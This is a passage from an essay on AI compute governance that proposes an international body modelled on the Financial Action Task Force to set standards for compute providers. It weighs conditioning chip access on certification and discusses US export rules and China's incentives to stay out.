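Banking again provides a model. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It writes standards, sends experts from member countries to assess other members, and publishes lists of countries that fall short. The standards are not binding, but economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being listed reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

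A body for compute similar to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) could agree on thresholds, record formats and rules for customer checks, so that developers would gain little by moving between member countries. It could also let a provider file one report that all members accept, which would lower costs for smaller companies. Its task would be easier than the FATF's in one way, because far fewer countries have large AI clusters than have banks.

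The FATF's results show the risk of relying on laws alone. In 2022, it found that 52% of countries had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9% were enforcing them effectively. Compute providers would depend on the same ownership information. The FATF was also slow, taking 11 years to publish its first list of uncooperative countries. A compute body would need to inspect clusters and compare chip sales with declared capacity from the start, instead of mainly reviewing legislation.

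A list of countries that don't check AI workloads would also need its own penalty. Banks avoid listed countries because dealing with them is risky and costly, but an AI developer might seek out a country because it has no checks. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) suggests making a country's access to specialised chips depend on certification by an international body. This should be a strong incentive, because a country can't attract large AI customers without advanced chips, and few companies can make them.

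The incentive is strongest before the chips arrive but persists afterwards, because a fixed stock of chips soon falls behind the frontier. If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, a country that left the scheme with a cluster just large enough for frontier training would have only a quarter of the necessary compute a year later. It could still train models above a fixed threshold such as 10²⁵ FLOP, so cutting off new chips would be more effective at keeping the country from the frontier than at enforcing a law based on such a threshold.

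The United States already attaches conditions to some chip sales. For example, certain Chinese buyers must check their remote users. A wider scheme could give cloud companies everywhere easier access to chips if they keep accurate records and accept inspections. It would be fairer than the exemption for American companies in the November rule, because a Malaysian provider with good checks could qualify on the same terms as Microsoft.

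China is the hardest country to include, because conditional access works only if joining brings a reward, and the United States restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips however well they monitor their customers. China therefore has little reason to join, and some reason to offer its own chips to countries that don't want inspections. For now, a scheme without China could still cover most of the world's AI compute, since five American companies own 71% of it. Its members would have to accept the same checks on their own companies, or other governments would reasonably see the scheme as a way to protect American cloud providers.
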